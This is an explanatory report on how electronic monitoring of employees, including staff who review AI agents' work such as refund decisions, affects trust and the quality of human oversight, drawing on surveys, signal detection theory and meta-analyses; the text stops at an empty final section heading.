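# How Workplace Monitoring of Staff and AI Assistants Affects Trust and Human Oversight

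## Who monitors whom when staff work with AI

Electronic performance monitoring is the use of technology to observe, record and analyse information about how employees do their jobs. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment defined the practice in 1987, when it was used mainly in call centres, and researchers had noticed it in other industries by the early 1990s, according to *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace* (2021), a review of three decades of studies. With AI, software can now also sort and profile workers from the data and help managers decide whom to promote or dismiss.

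Employers have also brought AI into the same workplaces to do some of the work, which someone has to check. Often an employee whose own work is monitored does the checking. It is an open question whether being monitored makes people better or worse at catching the AI's mistakes, and how it affects their trust in the employer and in the AI.

### Three arrangements in one job

AI monitoring staff is the most familiar arrangement. In 2026 Burger King announced Patty, a chatbot for staff headsets that tracks whether cashiers say please and thank you, according to KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026). Plenty of monitoring needs no AI. *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes a pharmacist whose managers tracked the number and length of her appointments, which a simple timer could do, and then told her to spend less time with patients.

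When staff monitor AI, researchers call it human oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people watch the system's operation and output, and step in when they judge it necessary or when a set criterion or the law requires it. In what follows, a reviewer is a person whose job includes checking, approving or correcting an AI system's work. More and more of that work comes from AI agents, which use software tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human input in between.

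Employers can also monitor how staff use or check AI, and records that could support this already exist. Illingworth (2026) points out in *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* that Microsoft's compliance software audits every exchange with its Copilot assistant and copies prompts and answers into a hidden folder of the employee's mailbox. Illingworth adds that no employer is known to have disciplined anyone for the contents of such a log.

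All of this can happen in a single job. Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, and proposes a full refund, a partial refund or a refusal. A reviewer approves or overrides each proposal. A dashboard records how long she spends on each case and what share of the proposals she overrides.

The refund reviewer oversees an AI, and her employer monitors how she does it by tracking her review time and override rate. If software reads those figures and flags her to a manager as slow, then AI is monitoring her too, much as it monitors the cashier in the headset. Gaube and colleagues argue that good oversight often needs several layers, such as a senior radiologist auditing the decisions of the radiologists who check a diagnostic tool. A manager adds such a layer by using the refund dashboard to find out where reviewers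 miss errors. But a manager could instead use it to speed reviewers up, and the reviewer may not be able to tell which is happening.

### How common the arrangements are

Estimates of staff monitoring depend heavily on who is asked. Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu reported in 2025 on an OECD survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. About 90% of the American managers said their firms had tools to monitor workers, compared with an average of 67% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain and 32% in Japan. In the United States, 55% of firms monitored workers' conversations, according to TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD.

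Workers report much less monitoring. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre surveyed workers across the EU in 2024 and 2025 and received 70,316 responses, according to Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace*. The centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) reports that 37% said a system automatically tracked their working hours and 36% said track cards logged their entry, exit or movement, but only 14% said cameras monitored their activities. In Eurofound's *A new world of work*, 17% of European workers said a computer programme monitored their performance to a large or some extent.

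These numbers can be partly reconciled because a manager may report a tool that covers only one department, while a worker answers only for herself. The surveys also count tools as simple as a time clock, and a tool doesn't have to use AI to be included. For software that tracks performance, the figure in Europe is probably closer to 17% than to 67%.

The most direct evidence on agents comes from software development. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April 2026. Its report, *Agents on a leash* (2026), found that 59% used AI agents at work, up from 31% in 2025, and that daily use had risen from 14% to 37%. These increases call for some caution because the 2025 figures come from a much larger annual survey with different respondents. The share who used neither agents nor any other AI tool also rose, from 14%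 to 21%, which suggests that the two samples differ.

The same survey suggests that people still check what agents do, or at least can. Some 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own, and 60% block agents from making unapproved changes to systems. Accuracy worried 82% of respondents, and security and data privacy worried 77% (Salivio, 2026, *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*). These figures don't measure how carefully people check before approving.

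Outside software, agents seem to be less common than AI in general. A Gallup poll of 23,717 US employees in February 2026 found that half used AI in their jobs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* placed 16% of surveyed AI users in an advanced group that runs agents on multi-step work. However, these surveys count AI users, who do not necessarily review the AI's work.

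There is less systematic evidence on employers who track their staff's use of AI, but Amazon is one documented case. HCAMag's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'* reports that an internal leaderboard called KiroRank scored employees on their activity on Kiro, the company's AI platform for developers. It counted tokens, the small chunks of text that AI models process. Amazon also wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, the Miami Herald reported. Some staff responded by running up tokens to raise their rank. Several admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated, one of them after management complained that they used AI too little. Amazon shut the leaderboard down on 29 May 2026.

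Accounts differ on how far Amazon was responsible for the KiroRank leaderboard. Amazon said that a group of employees had built it informally, though the company does track token use to measure costs, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon shuts down employee-built KiroRank leaderboard* (2026). The Miami Herald reported that KiroRank's replacement measures how much AI-assisted code ships. Neither measure shows whether anyone checked the code well. The cybersecurity company Mimecast explicitly links AI to appraisal. It formally grades employees on AI but gives no credit for time saved, according to Stoller's *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (2026).

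### Trust in the employer, trust in the AI

In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, expecting them to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. People form this trust by judging the other party's ability, goodwill and integrity. On this definition, an employer who has to watch every move is managing without trust. The refund reviewer trusts her employer if she is willing, for instance, to take her time over a hard case without fearing that the dashboard will cost her a bonus.

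John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) is the usual reference on trust in machines. It treats trust as an attitude, the belief that a system will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you could lose something. That trust depends on how well the system performs, how it works and what its designers built it for. The reviewer's trust in the agent is her belief that its refund decisions are usually sound.

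A reviewer's trust in her employer and her trust in the AI agent can change independently. If the shop announces that override rates will count towards dismissals, she may trust her employer much less without changing her view of the agent. If an update leaves the agent paying out on obvious fraud, she should trust the agent less, but her view of the employer need not change. Amazon told staff that token counts would not affect their performance reviews, but several employees said they worried that managers were watching anyway, as Fortune (2026) reported. They doubted their employer's word, not the quality of Kiro's code. The two attitudes can still affect each other. A reviewer who suspects that the company is using her corrections to replace her may come to resent both the company and the agent. But if a study asks workers only whether they "trust AI at work", researchers cannot tell which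 attitude it measured.

### Reliance is something else again

Reliance means acting on an AI system's output, whereas trust is an attitude towards the system. The refund reviewer might distrust the agent and still approve nearly everything, because she has a minute per case and a dashboard times her. Or she might trust it and still check every tenth case closely because company rules require it.

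Surveys of developers show that people can use AI heavily without trusting it much. Between 2024 and 2025, the share who used AI or planned to rose from 76% to 84%, while the share who distrusted its accuracy rose from 31% to 46%, according to Tech Brew (2025), reporting on Stack Overflow's annual survey. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 80% of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day. Only 7% trusted it for many tasks including important decisions, and the largest group, 48%, trusted it when they could easily verify the output. These figures measure use rather than reliance, and a developer who uses AI all day but tests every line is not relying on it very much.

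Overreliance is the harmful case, in which a person accepts wrong AI output that they could have rejected. Surveys are poorly suited to finding it because people who accept a wrong answer usually don't know it. This limits what can be concluded from SurveyMonkey's (2026) report that workers who use AI "show no signs of overreliance". Detecting overreliance requires comparing people's decisions with the right answers.

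### What counts as good oversight

Oversight quality is how well reviewers catch and correct AI errors without rejecting sound work. Measuring it requires counting errors caught, false alarms (sound decisions that the reviewer overrides) and successful corrections. Corrections need a separate count because a reviewer may rightly see that a partial refund is too small and then enter another wrong amount.

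The dashboard's override rate is a poor substitute for these counts. For example, suppose the agent makes 1,000 refund decisions, 50 of them wrong, and two reviewers each check every decision.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions overridden, out of 1,000 | 60 | 60 |
| Errors caught, out of 50 | 40 | 10 |
| False alarms, out of 950 sound decisions | 20 | 50 |
| Successful corrections | 36 | 9 |
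| Wrong outcomes after review | 34 | 91 |

Both reviewers override 6% of the agent's decisions, and they may well take the same time per case. Reviewer A misses 10 of the agent's errors, corrects 4 others wrongly, and overturns 20 correct decisions. That leaves 34 wrong outcomes, compared with 50 if the agent had worked alone. Reviewer B leaves 91, so the shop would do better without her. To tell the two apart, the employer has to know which of the agent's decisions were wrong, which it can't learn by counting clicks or timing reviews.

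Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so wrongly refusing one $2,000 refund may matter more than wrongly refusing a dozen $5 refunds. They also treat monitoring as a signal detection task, distinguishing between how well a reviewer tells faulty work from sound work (sensitivity) and how much suspicion she needs before she flags something (criterion).

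### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person's oversight works only if the person meets four conditions, and that meeting all four is enough.

According to Sterz and colleagues, a shop employee who oversees an AI agent handling refunds needs four things. The first is causal power, the ability to affect the system or its effects. If the refund leaves the shop's account before she clicks, her override button is what they call a pseudo-option. The second is epistemic access, or sufficient knowledge of the situation she is deciding on. For refunds, she would need to see the customer's message, the order history and the shop's rules as well as the agent's verdict. The third is self-control, which means that she can choose any course open to her and follow it through, including by keeping her attention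 on the task. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person watching over a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders. The fourth is fitting intentions, which means that she wants to reduce the risks, with due regard for the other interests at stake.

They argue that the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for an outcome, so effective oversight amounts to moral responsibility plus the right intentions. Some experimental evidence supports the link between power and responsibility. In *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than overseers who had such a choice. But this finding is about how people felt, and does not show whether they caught fewer errors.

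The framework is a conceptual argument, and words such as "sufficient" are deliberately vague because a refund desk and an intensive care ward need different things. An employer therefore cannot tell from the list whether its reviewers know enough, and still has to count their errors. The list is more useful for finding out what went wrong when there are too many errors, because it helps separate failures that look the same from outside. A reviewer who approves a fraudulent refund may not have seen the evidence, may have stopped paying attention, or may have seen the problem and let it go.

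The refund dashboard can affect several of these conditions. A target for review time can leave the reviewer too few seconds to read the order history, and Sterz and colleagues list time pressure among the things that undermine both knowledge and the power to act. Tracking the override rate could improve or weaken her oversight. Sterz and colleagues hypothesize that a reviewer who expects to explain herself may pay closer attention and try harder to understand each case, but also that a reviewer who must file a report after every override may let a bad decision stand if she doubts that she could justify changing it.

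## What theories of fairness, attention and incentives predict

Several theories, most of them older than AI, make conflicting predictions about how monitoring will affect a reviewer's checking. Some deal with how workers react to treatment they consider unfair, and others with how attention changes when somebody is watching or when very little happens for hours. Signal detection theory can be used to calculate how a reviewer's mistakes change when the consequences she faces for them change.

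### Fairness and voluntary care

Organizational justice is how fair workers judge their employer to be. Researchers usually split it into four parts, as *Well-Being and the Social Environment of Work* does. Distributive justice is the fairness of outcomes such as pay, and procedural justice is the fairness of how the employer decides them. Interpersonal justice is about whether managers treat people politely and with respect, and informational justice is about whether they explain their decisions truthfully.

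The refund dashboard could be unfair in any of these ways. The reviewer might lose a bonus for slow work in a month when she was assigned the hardest cases (distributive). The dashboard might count every override against her, even the correct ones (procedural). Her manager might read out her figures in front of the team (interpersonal). He might also never tell her what the figures are for (informational).

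The psychologist Gerald Leventhal offered a more detailed checklist for procedures. As *Weaponizing the Appraisal* summarizes it, a fair procedure is consistent, free from bias, based on accurate information, open to correction, representative of the people it affects, and ethical. An override rate does badly on accuracy, as the comparison of Reviewers A and B showed. But the list doesn't rule out monitoring. If a manager has been judging reviewers by how busy they look, accurately counting the errors they catch would be fairer and might raise the reviewers' trust in the employer.

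For unfair monitoring to lead to poor oversight, the reviewer has to judge it unfair, take that as evidence about her employer's integrity and goodwill, trust the employer less, and then cut back on effort that nobody can demand of her. In theory, she cuts back because workers repay good treatment with extra effort and withhold it when they are treated badly. Psychologists call this extra effort organizational citizenship behaviour. It probably includes much careful checking, because the dashboard records that she spent 50 seconds on a case but not whether she spent them reading the order history.

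Researchers have found modest associations along parts of this path. *Dark Tetrad and workplace deviance* cites pooled studies in which the average correlation with counterproductive behaviour at work was −0.22 for procedural justice and −0.28 for distributive justice. A correlation of −0.28 means that differences in perceived fairness account for about 8% of the differences in bad behaviour. The four parts of fairness also correlate strongly with each other, so it is hard to tell which matters most.

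It is also uncertain whether perceived fairness leads to trust or the other way around. *Organizational justice, trust, and identification and their effects on organizational commitment*, a study of hospital nurses, builds on the idea that fair treatment leads to trust. *Motivation and Justice at Work* instead lists trust in the organization among the predictors of perceived justice. Our refund reviewer may distrust the shop because its dashboard is unfair, or she may think the dashboard is unfair because she already distrusts the shop. These studies are about employees in general, so the full path from monitoring to missed AI errors remains a prediction.

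### Having someone watch

Social facilitation is the tendency of people to do better at easy or well-practised tasks, and worse at difficult or unfamiliar ones, when others are present. The psychologist Robert Zajonc proposed the best-known explanation in 1965. He argued that the presence of others raises arousal, which makes people more likely to give whatever response comes most readily. That response is usually right on an easy task but often wrong on a hard one. Other psychologists have attributed the effect to worry about the onlooker's judgement, or to attention divided between the onlooker and the task. Software that reports to a manager could plausibly have the same effect as an onlooker who is physically present, and experimenters have tested this.

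Reviewing can involve both easy and hard tasks. Within a minute, a reviewer may compare a refund with the price on a receipt, which is easy, and need to notice that a customer's story contradicts a message from last month, which is hard. If the theory holds, monitoring should help her catch more of the plain errors but cause her to miss more of the subtle ones.

Zajonc's explanation also implies that monitoring might make reviewers quicker to approve errors. When an agent is right 98 times out of 100, its reviewer's readiest response is to click "approve", and the arousal of being watched would strengthen that habit. This is an inference from the theory, not a finding, but it means that long practice at reviewing does not guarantee that monitoring will help.

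### Watching for rare errors

People get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them, an effect called the vigilance decrement. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this by having people watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, concluded from this line of research that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens.

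Psychologists disagree about why attention lapses during long periods of watching. Some think the job is so dull that the mind wanders, while others think sustained watching is hard mental work that uses up a limited capacity. The disagreement matters for workplace monitoring because being observed by a manager might relieve boredom but would add to the strain on someone already worn out.

A refund reviewer only partly resembles Mackworth's volunteers. The faults she looks for are rare, but she makes a decision every minute or so. The comparison better fits someone who supervises an agent through a long task and has nothing to decide unless something goes wrong.

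Complacency can look like the inattention that comes with long hours on shift, but it grows with the system's good record, so a complacent reviewer may check poorly even at the start of a shift. Bainbridge expected operators to stop monitoring a system effectively once it had worked acceptably for a long time. *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone* (Lehle and Kaesmayr, 2026) argues that when automation is highly reliable, oversight that relies on detecting errors after the fact fails for both reasons. Poor monitoring may not require a long good record, either. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), only 12.5% of the 48 physicians studied reported noticing that an AI was getting steadily worse.

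Bainbridge's wider argument was about industrial plants and flight decks, and by "irony" she meant a result directly opposite to what one would expect. Designers automate a process because they consider its human operator unreliable, then leave that operator the jobs they couldn't work out how to automate. One of these jobs is checking the automation, which she called an "impossible task" because the company installed the automation to do the work better than the operator, who then has no clear basis for overruling it.

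Bainbridge's objection seems too strong for refunds. A shop uses an AI agent because it is cheap and fast, not because it has better judgement, and a person who spends ten minutes on a case can usually tell whether the customer deserved the money. Bainbridge accepted that a person can still judge whether a computer's decisions are broadly acceptable. Her objection is stronger where the reviewer has only seconds per case, or where the AI's judgement is better than the reviewer's.

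Her point about skill carries over more easily. Operators who only monitor lose their skill through lack of practice, but they still have to take over when something unusual goes wrong. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. A reviewer who has only ever approved or overridden an agent's refund proposals won't have the experience of a predecessor who decided refunds herself for five years. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review published thirty years later, found that the ironies had persisted as the technology became faster and more reliable.

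Bainbridge also doubted some of the obvious remedies. She observed that making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention to the readings, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The same is presumably true of ticking a box that says "I have checked this order". She thought it a mistake to raise the computer's failure rate artificially to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She preferred automatic alarms, though she asked who would notice when an alarm had failed.

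One of her examples is an automated plant she knew of, where managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Supervision there kept people from intervening. She doesn't say whether the plant ran better as a result, but the example suggests that staff under observation may do more of what they think the boss wants, which may not mean they check the process better.

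### Where the predictions conflict

Suppose the shop switches on its dashboard when the refund reviewer is four hours into her shift. Monitoring should help most this late in the shift if boredom has dulled her attention, but do the most harm if the work has exhausted her. Social facilitation theory predicts that the hour matters less than whether she finds the cases easy.

Under justice theory, the result depends on what a reviewer thinks of the dashboard. Two reviewers with the same skill, cases and software could react in opposite ways if only one had a manager who explained the dashboard's purpose. The other theories give little reason to expect this. The harm should also build up slowly, because reviewers need time to see how managers use the figures and to lose trust in them.

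Several of these theories could be right about the same reviewer at different times, so studies of different lengths could find different effects. An hour in a laboratory is long enough to produce arousal, and perhaps a vigilance decrement, but volunteers who will never see the experimenter again have little reason to withdraw goodwill. A year of workplace records might show the loss of trust but miss a brief improvement in the first week.

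Most of these theories predict only whether a reviewer will do better or worse. This is a weakness because "worse" could mean that she misses more faults or that she overturns more sound decisions, and an employer can cause either one while trying to prevent the other.

### Suspicion and the threshold for acting on it

Signal detection theory separates these two kinds of mistake. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. In their account, features of the task, system and person can affect both an overseer's sensitivity and her response bias, meaning how readily she calls an output faulty. They consider the theory straightforward to apply to inaccurate outputs. For unfair outputs, someone first has to choose a standard of fairness, because without one nobody can say which of her objections were right.

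The model represents the reviewer's suspicion of each refund decision she reads as a point on a single scale. Faulty decisions arouse more suspicion on average than sound ones, but some sound decisions look odd and some faulty ones look fine. In the standard version, the suspicion levels for sound and faulty decisions form two bell curves of equal width that partly overlap.

Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. At d' = 0, she can't tell faulty cases from sound ones. The criterion, written c, is the level of suspicion at which she flags a case, measured from the midpoint between the peaks. At c = 0, she favors neither flagging nor approving. A positive c means she needs stronger suspicion to flag a case and so tends to approve, and a negative c means she flags readily.

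These two numbers determine how often she is right. The hit rate H is the share of faulty decisions that she flags, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of sound decisions that she flags:

H = Φ(d'/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d'/2 − c)

Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above the mean. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(0.75) is about 0.77.

An employer who knows H and F can also use the formulas in Stanislaw and Todorov's *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (1999) to calculate a reviewer's sensitivity, d' = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F), and criterion, c = −½[Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]. In the earlier table, Reviewer A has d' ≈ 2.9 and c ≈ 0.6, while Reviewer B has d' ≈ 0.8 and c ≈ 1.2. Reviewer B's main weakness is distinguishing good decisions from bad ones, so telling her to be more suspicious would catch more errors but also produce many more false alarms.

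Where should a reviewer set her criterion? Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, derives the answer from two considerations: how common faults are, and what each mistake costs. She should flag a case when the expected cost of approving it exceeds the expected cost of flagging it. That happens when the evidence favours "faulty" over "sound" by a ratio of more than

β = ((1 − p)/p) × (false-alarm cost / miss cost)

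where p is the share of decisions that are faulty. With two equal bell curves, a case that lies a distance c above the midpoint favours "faulty" by a ratio of e^(c·d'). Setting that equal to β gives the best criterion:

c = ln β / d'

The best criterion is higher when faults are rare and lower when missing one would do serious harm. Landy gives the example of airport baggage screeners, who very rarely encounter a bomb but could cause a disaster by missing one. Landy cites evidence suggesting that people set their criteria badly when the odds of a fault are far from even, as they are for anyone reviewing a fairly good AI agent. A reviewer's criterion may therefore be some way from the best one even before her employer starts monitoring her.

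### What monitoring does to the threshold

Suppose the refund agent improves and now makes 20 faulty decisions in every 1,000. A false alarm costs the shop $2 in staff time, and a missed fault costs $98, or 49 times as much. Sound decisions also outnumber faulty ones 49 to 1 (980 to 20). The two ratios cancel, so β = 1 and the best criterion is c = 0. With d' = 1.5, the reviewer catches about 15 of the 20 faults and raises 222 false alarms.

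The shop then starts tracking overrides. Every false alarm goes on her record and she may have to defend it, while a missed fault usually goes unnoticed. Suppose this makes a false alarm feel about 4.5 times as bad to her as before, as though it cost $9 instead of $2. Then β is about 4.5, its logarithm is about 1.5, and her best criterion moves to 1.5/1.5 = 1. She now catches 8 faults and raises 39 false alarms.

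| Reviewer | Faults caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 980 | Cases judged correctly | Cost of mistakes to the shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 98% | $1,960 |
| d' = 1.5, c = 0 | 15 | 222 | 77% | $890 |
| d' = 1.5, c = 1 | 8 | 39 | 95% | $1,250 |
| d' = 1.5, c = −1 | 19 | 587 | 41% | $1,250 |
| d' = 2.5, c = 0 | 18 | 104 | 89% | $410 |

(The costs come from unrounded figures and assume that she corrects every fault she catches.)

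The reviewer has become more reluctant to act on her suspicions, but she is no better at recognising a bad refund, and the cases are the same as before. On a dashboard, this would look like progress. Her override rate falls from 24% to 5%, much closer to the true fault rate of 2%, and the share of cases she judges correctly rises from 77% to 95%. Approving every case without reading it would raise that share to 98%.

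Monitoring can also lower the criterion. If the shop punishes missed faults and ignores false alarms, so that a miss feels 4.5 times as bad as before, her criterion drops to −1. She catches 19 faults and wrongly flags 587 sound decisions, more than half of the total. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, warn test designers that scoring only hits rewards candidates for being suspicious. They are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI, and they score both the errors a candidate catches and the sound statements the candidate leaves alone. They record time but keep it out of the score, since a candidate who submits the AI's output without reading it will always be the fastest.

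Moving the criterion can help. If the reviewer was already at c = 1 because she disliked arguing with customers, a modest penalty for missed faults could bring her back to 0 and save the shop money. Problems arise when errors have different consequences for her than for the shop. Gaube and colleagues note that the consequences overseers expect from errors and interventions shape how they interpret what they see, and that productivity targets can reward quick acceptance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) accordingly includes the principle that overriding should not harm an overseer's career under a throughput metric.

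Better discrimination reduces both misses and false alarms, which no shift of the criterion can do. If training, more time or a clearer display of the order history raises d' to 2.5, the reviewer at c = 0 catches 18 faults with 104 false alarms, and the cost of the mistakes falls by more than half.

In some real cases, the criterion has shifted with apparently no change in discrimination. Quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual reason is a change in response bias, with inspectors becoming less willing to call an item faulty. Some of the vigilance decrement that looks like failing attention may therefore be a stricter threshold. AI overseers can show a similar pattern. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models audit recommendations, each with a written account of how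 another AI had supposedly reached it. The models caught at least 99% of the errors however detailed the account was, but longer accounts raised the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model rejected from 58% to 96%. This is not direct evidence about people under monitoring, but it shows why a catch rate alone is a poor measure of an overseer.

The model also suggests that some complacency is reasonable. If the agent improves further and makes only 5 faulty decisions in 1,000, with costs unchanged, the best criterion for a reviewer with d' = 1.5 rises to about 0.9. Her hit rate should then fall from 77% to 43%. A manager might accuse her of inattention when she is responding correctly to a better agent. In Peh and colleagues' terms, she overrelies on the AI only if her criterion is too lenient towards it for the stakes.

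### Uneven errors and uneven effort

The arithmetic treats all the agent's faults as one kind. In practice, an agent might make an obvious error, such as paying the same customer twice, and also a subtle one, such as applying last month's returns policy in a way that looks normal. Suppose that 10 of the 20 faults are obvious, averaging three standard deviations more suspicious than sound decisions, and the other 10 are subtle, averaging only half a standard deviation more. At the threshold that produces 222 false alarms, the reviewer catches all or nearly all of the obvious faults and 4 of the subtle ones. When monitoring moves her to the threshold that produces 39 false alarms, she still catches 9 obvious faults but only 1 subtle one. Most of the additional faults she misses are therefore subtle ones, which other safeguards are also likely to miss.

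Mixed errors also make d' harder to interpret. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, d' measures only sensitivity if both curves are normal and equally wide, and equal width is the more doubtful assumption. If the widths differ, d' changes with the criterion, and a manager could mistake a more cautious reviewer for a less perceptive one. Testing whether the widths are equal requires graded answers, such as how confident the reviewer was in each decision, because a record of approvals and overrides doesn't contain enough information.

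Small samples are a more ordinary problem. If each batch has 20 faults, a reviewer whose true hit rate is 77% will often catch 13 in one batch and 17 in the next by chance. Ranking staff on such figures would reward luck, which also fails the accuracy criterion on Leventhal's list.

Gaube and colleagues note that signs of trouble may drift over time or emerge only in aggregate. An agent that gives slightly smaller refunds to customers with foreign names could make a thousand decisions that each look acceptable, and no threshold for individual cases would expose the pattern. The model's single threshold can also be too simple when the AI gives its own warnings. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains why a person working with an automated classifier should use two thresholds, flagging more readily when the system has raised an alert and less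 readily when it hasn't.

The model takes d' as given, which is its most important simplification for monitoring. In practice, a reviewer decides how much to inspect before she makes up her mind. She can glance at the agent's summary, or she can open the order history and read the customer's messages, which takes longer but gives her a higher d'. Monitoring that makes her read more could therefore improve her discrimination, as its defenders hope. A speed target would reduce her discrimination and also make her more reluctant to override the agent. If hurrying cuts her d' from 1.5 to 1 while she still weighs false alarms 4.5 times too heavily, her best criterion rises from 1 to 1.5, because weaker evidence gives her less reason to risk an override. She then catches 3 of the 20 faults, with 22 false alarms.

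## Pooled studies and surveys of monitored workers

Employers who monitor staff usually expect better work, and agency theory in economics supports that expectation. Under this theory (in which the "agent" is the employee, not an AI system), workers know more than their employer about how hard they are trying, and some use that advantage to do less. Monitoring narrows the gap in knowledge, so it should raise performance. Researchers have tested this since the 1980s, mostly on call-centre staff and students, and there are now enough studies to average the results.

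*A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) pooled 94 samples covering 23,461 people and found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. It found that monitored workers were more stressed, and that workers had better attitudes where monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) pooled 70 samples and also found no relationship between monitoring and performance. The two teams searched much of the same literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

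### How large the effects are

Both teams report correlations, which run from −1 to 1, where 0 means that monitoring and the outcome are unrelated. The table compares Siegel and colleagues' figures with those in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, a 2020 draft by Ravid's team that covered 73 samples and 17,512 people. The draft's figures are not those in the published paper, but they help explain why pooled results differ.

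| Outcome | Siegel and colleagues | Ravid and colleagues, 2020 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) |
| Performance | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) | no separate figure |
| Perceived fairness | no figure | −0.04 (−0.16 to 0.09) |

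(The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.)

These effects are small. With a correlation of 0.11, if you picked one monitored and one unmonitored worker at random, the monitored worker would be more stressed about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if monitoring made no difference. Siegel and colleagues argue that small effects still matter because many people are monitored for hours a day over many years. That is plausible, but the effect could also fade as people get used to the software, and an average across mostly short studies can't show whether it does.

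The result for counterproductive behaviour is awkward for employers, who monitor partly to prevent it. Such behaviour includes working less than agreed, wasting the company's resources and humiliating colleagues. Earlier studies had found relationships in both directions, and the pooled correlation is based on only 11 samples.

The correlations also vary widely between studies. Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true correlation between monitoring and stress has a standard deviation of 0.18 across studies, which is larger than the average correlation. If the true effects follow a bell curve, monitoring goes with lower stress in roughly a quarter of settings and with better performance in a little under half. So an employer can't infer from an average of zero that its own monitoring has no effect.

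One possible reason monitoring did not improve performance is that employees concentrate on what the system measures and neglect the rest, as Siegel and colleagues point out. The studies they pooled mostly measured performance by speed, counts of correct entries or ratings of call-centre agents. When they separated quality from quantity, the correlation with monitoring was −0.01 for both, but the interval for quality runs from −0.12 to 0.10, which includes both a small benefit and a small harm.

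Some studies do find a benefit. Carroll (2006) pooled earlier research on monitoring used to give feedback and found that more monitoring went with better performance. Bhave (2014), in *The Invisible Eye*, used records that followed employees over time and found that call quality was better when assessments were closer together. This study compared frequent with infrequent assessment rather than monitoring with no monitoring, so it doesn't contradict the pooled result. It is also more relevant to an employer of reviewers, because the assessments concerned the quality of the work. But the finding is a correlation, and supervisors who assess calls often may also be better supervisors in other ways.

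### Why the pooled figures differ

Most of the gap on stress seems to come from how the two teams weighted their studies. The draft weighted each sample by its size, so large workplace surveys dominated the average. Siegel and colleagues used a method that gives small studies relatively more weight when results vary widely. Their 13 laboratory samples, with 651 people, showed no correlation with stress, while their 21 workplace samples, with 7,543 people, showed an average correlation of 0.16. Weighting those two averages by the number of people gives about 0.15. The draft's figure was 0.17 before Ravid's team corrected for imprecise questionnaires and 0.19 afterward.

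Weighting explains less of the gap on performance, where the same calculation moves Siegel and colleagues' result only from −0.01 to about 0.02. The kinds of monitoring each team counted may also matter. In the draft, the strongest correlation with performance on core tasks was 0.20, for monitoring with an administrative or safety purpose, a category that includes police body cameras. Siegel and colleagues left out a group of studies on electronic monitoring of hand-washing in hospitals because they considered hand-washing a single, well-defined behaviour. Social facilitation theory would predict that monitoring works better on simple behaviour like this than on tasks such as spotting a wrongly refused refund. If so, a pooled average will depend on how many studies of simple behaviour the researchers include.

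The draft also reported a small positive correlation (0.11) between monitoring and performance on core tasks across all purposes of monitoring. The published paper, which included 21 more samples, found no evidence that monitoring improved performance.

The difference between the two job satisfaction results is harder to explain, because weighting by the number of people would make it larger. Siegel and colleagues included surveys that asked workers how much monitoring they experienced, whereas the draft compared monitored people with unmonitored ones. But the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

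### Laboratory stress and workplace stress

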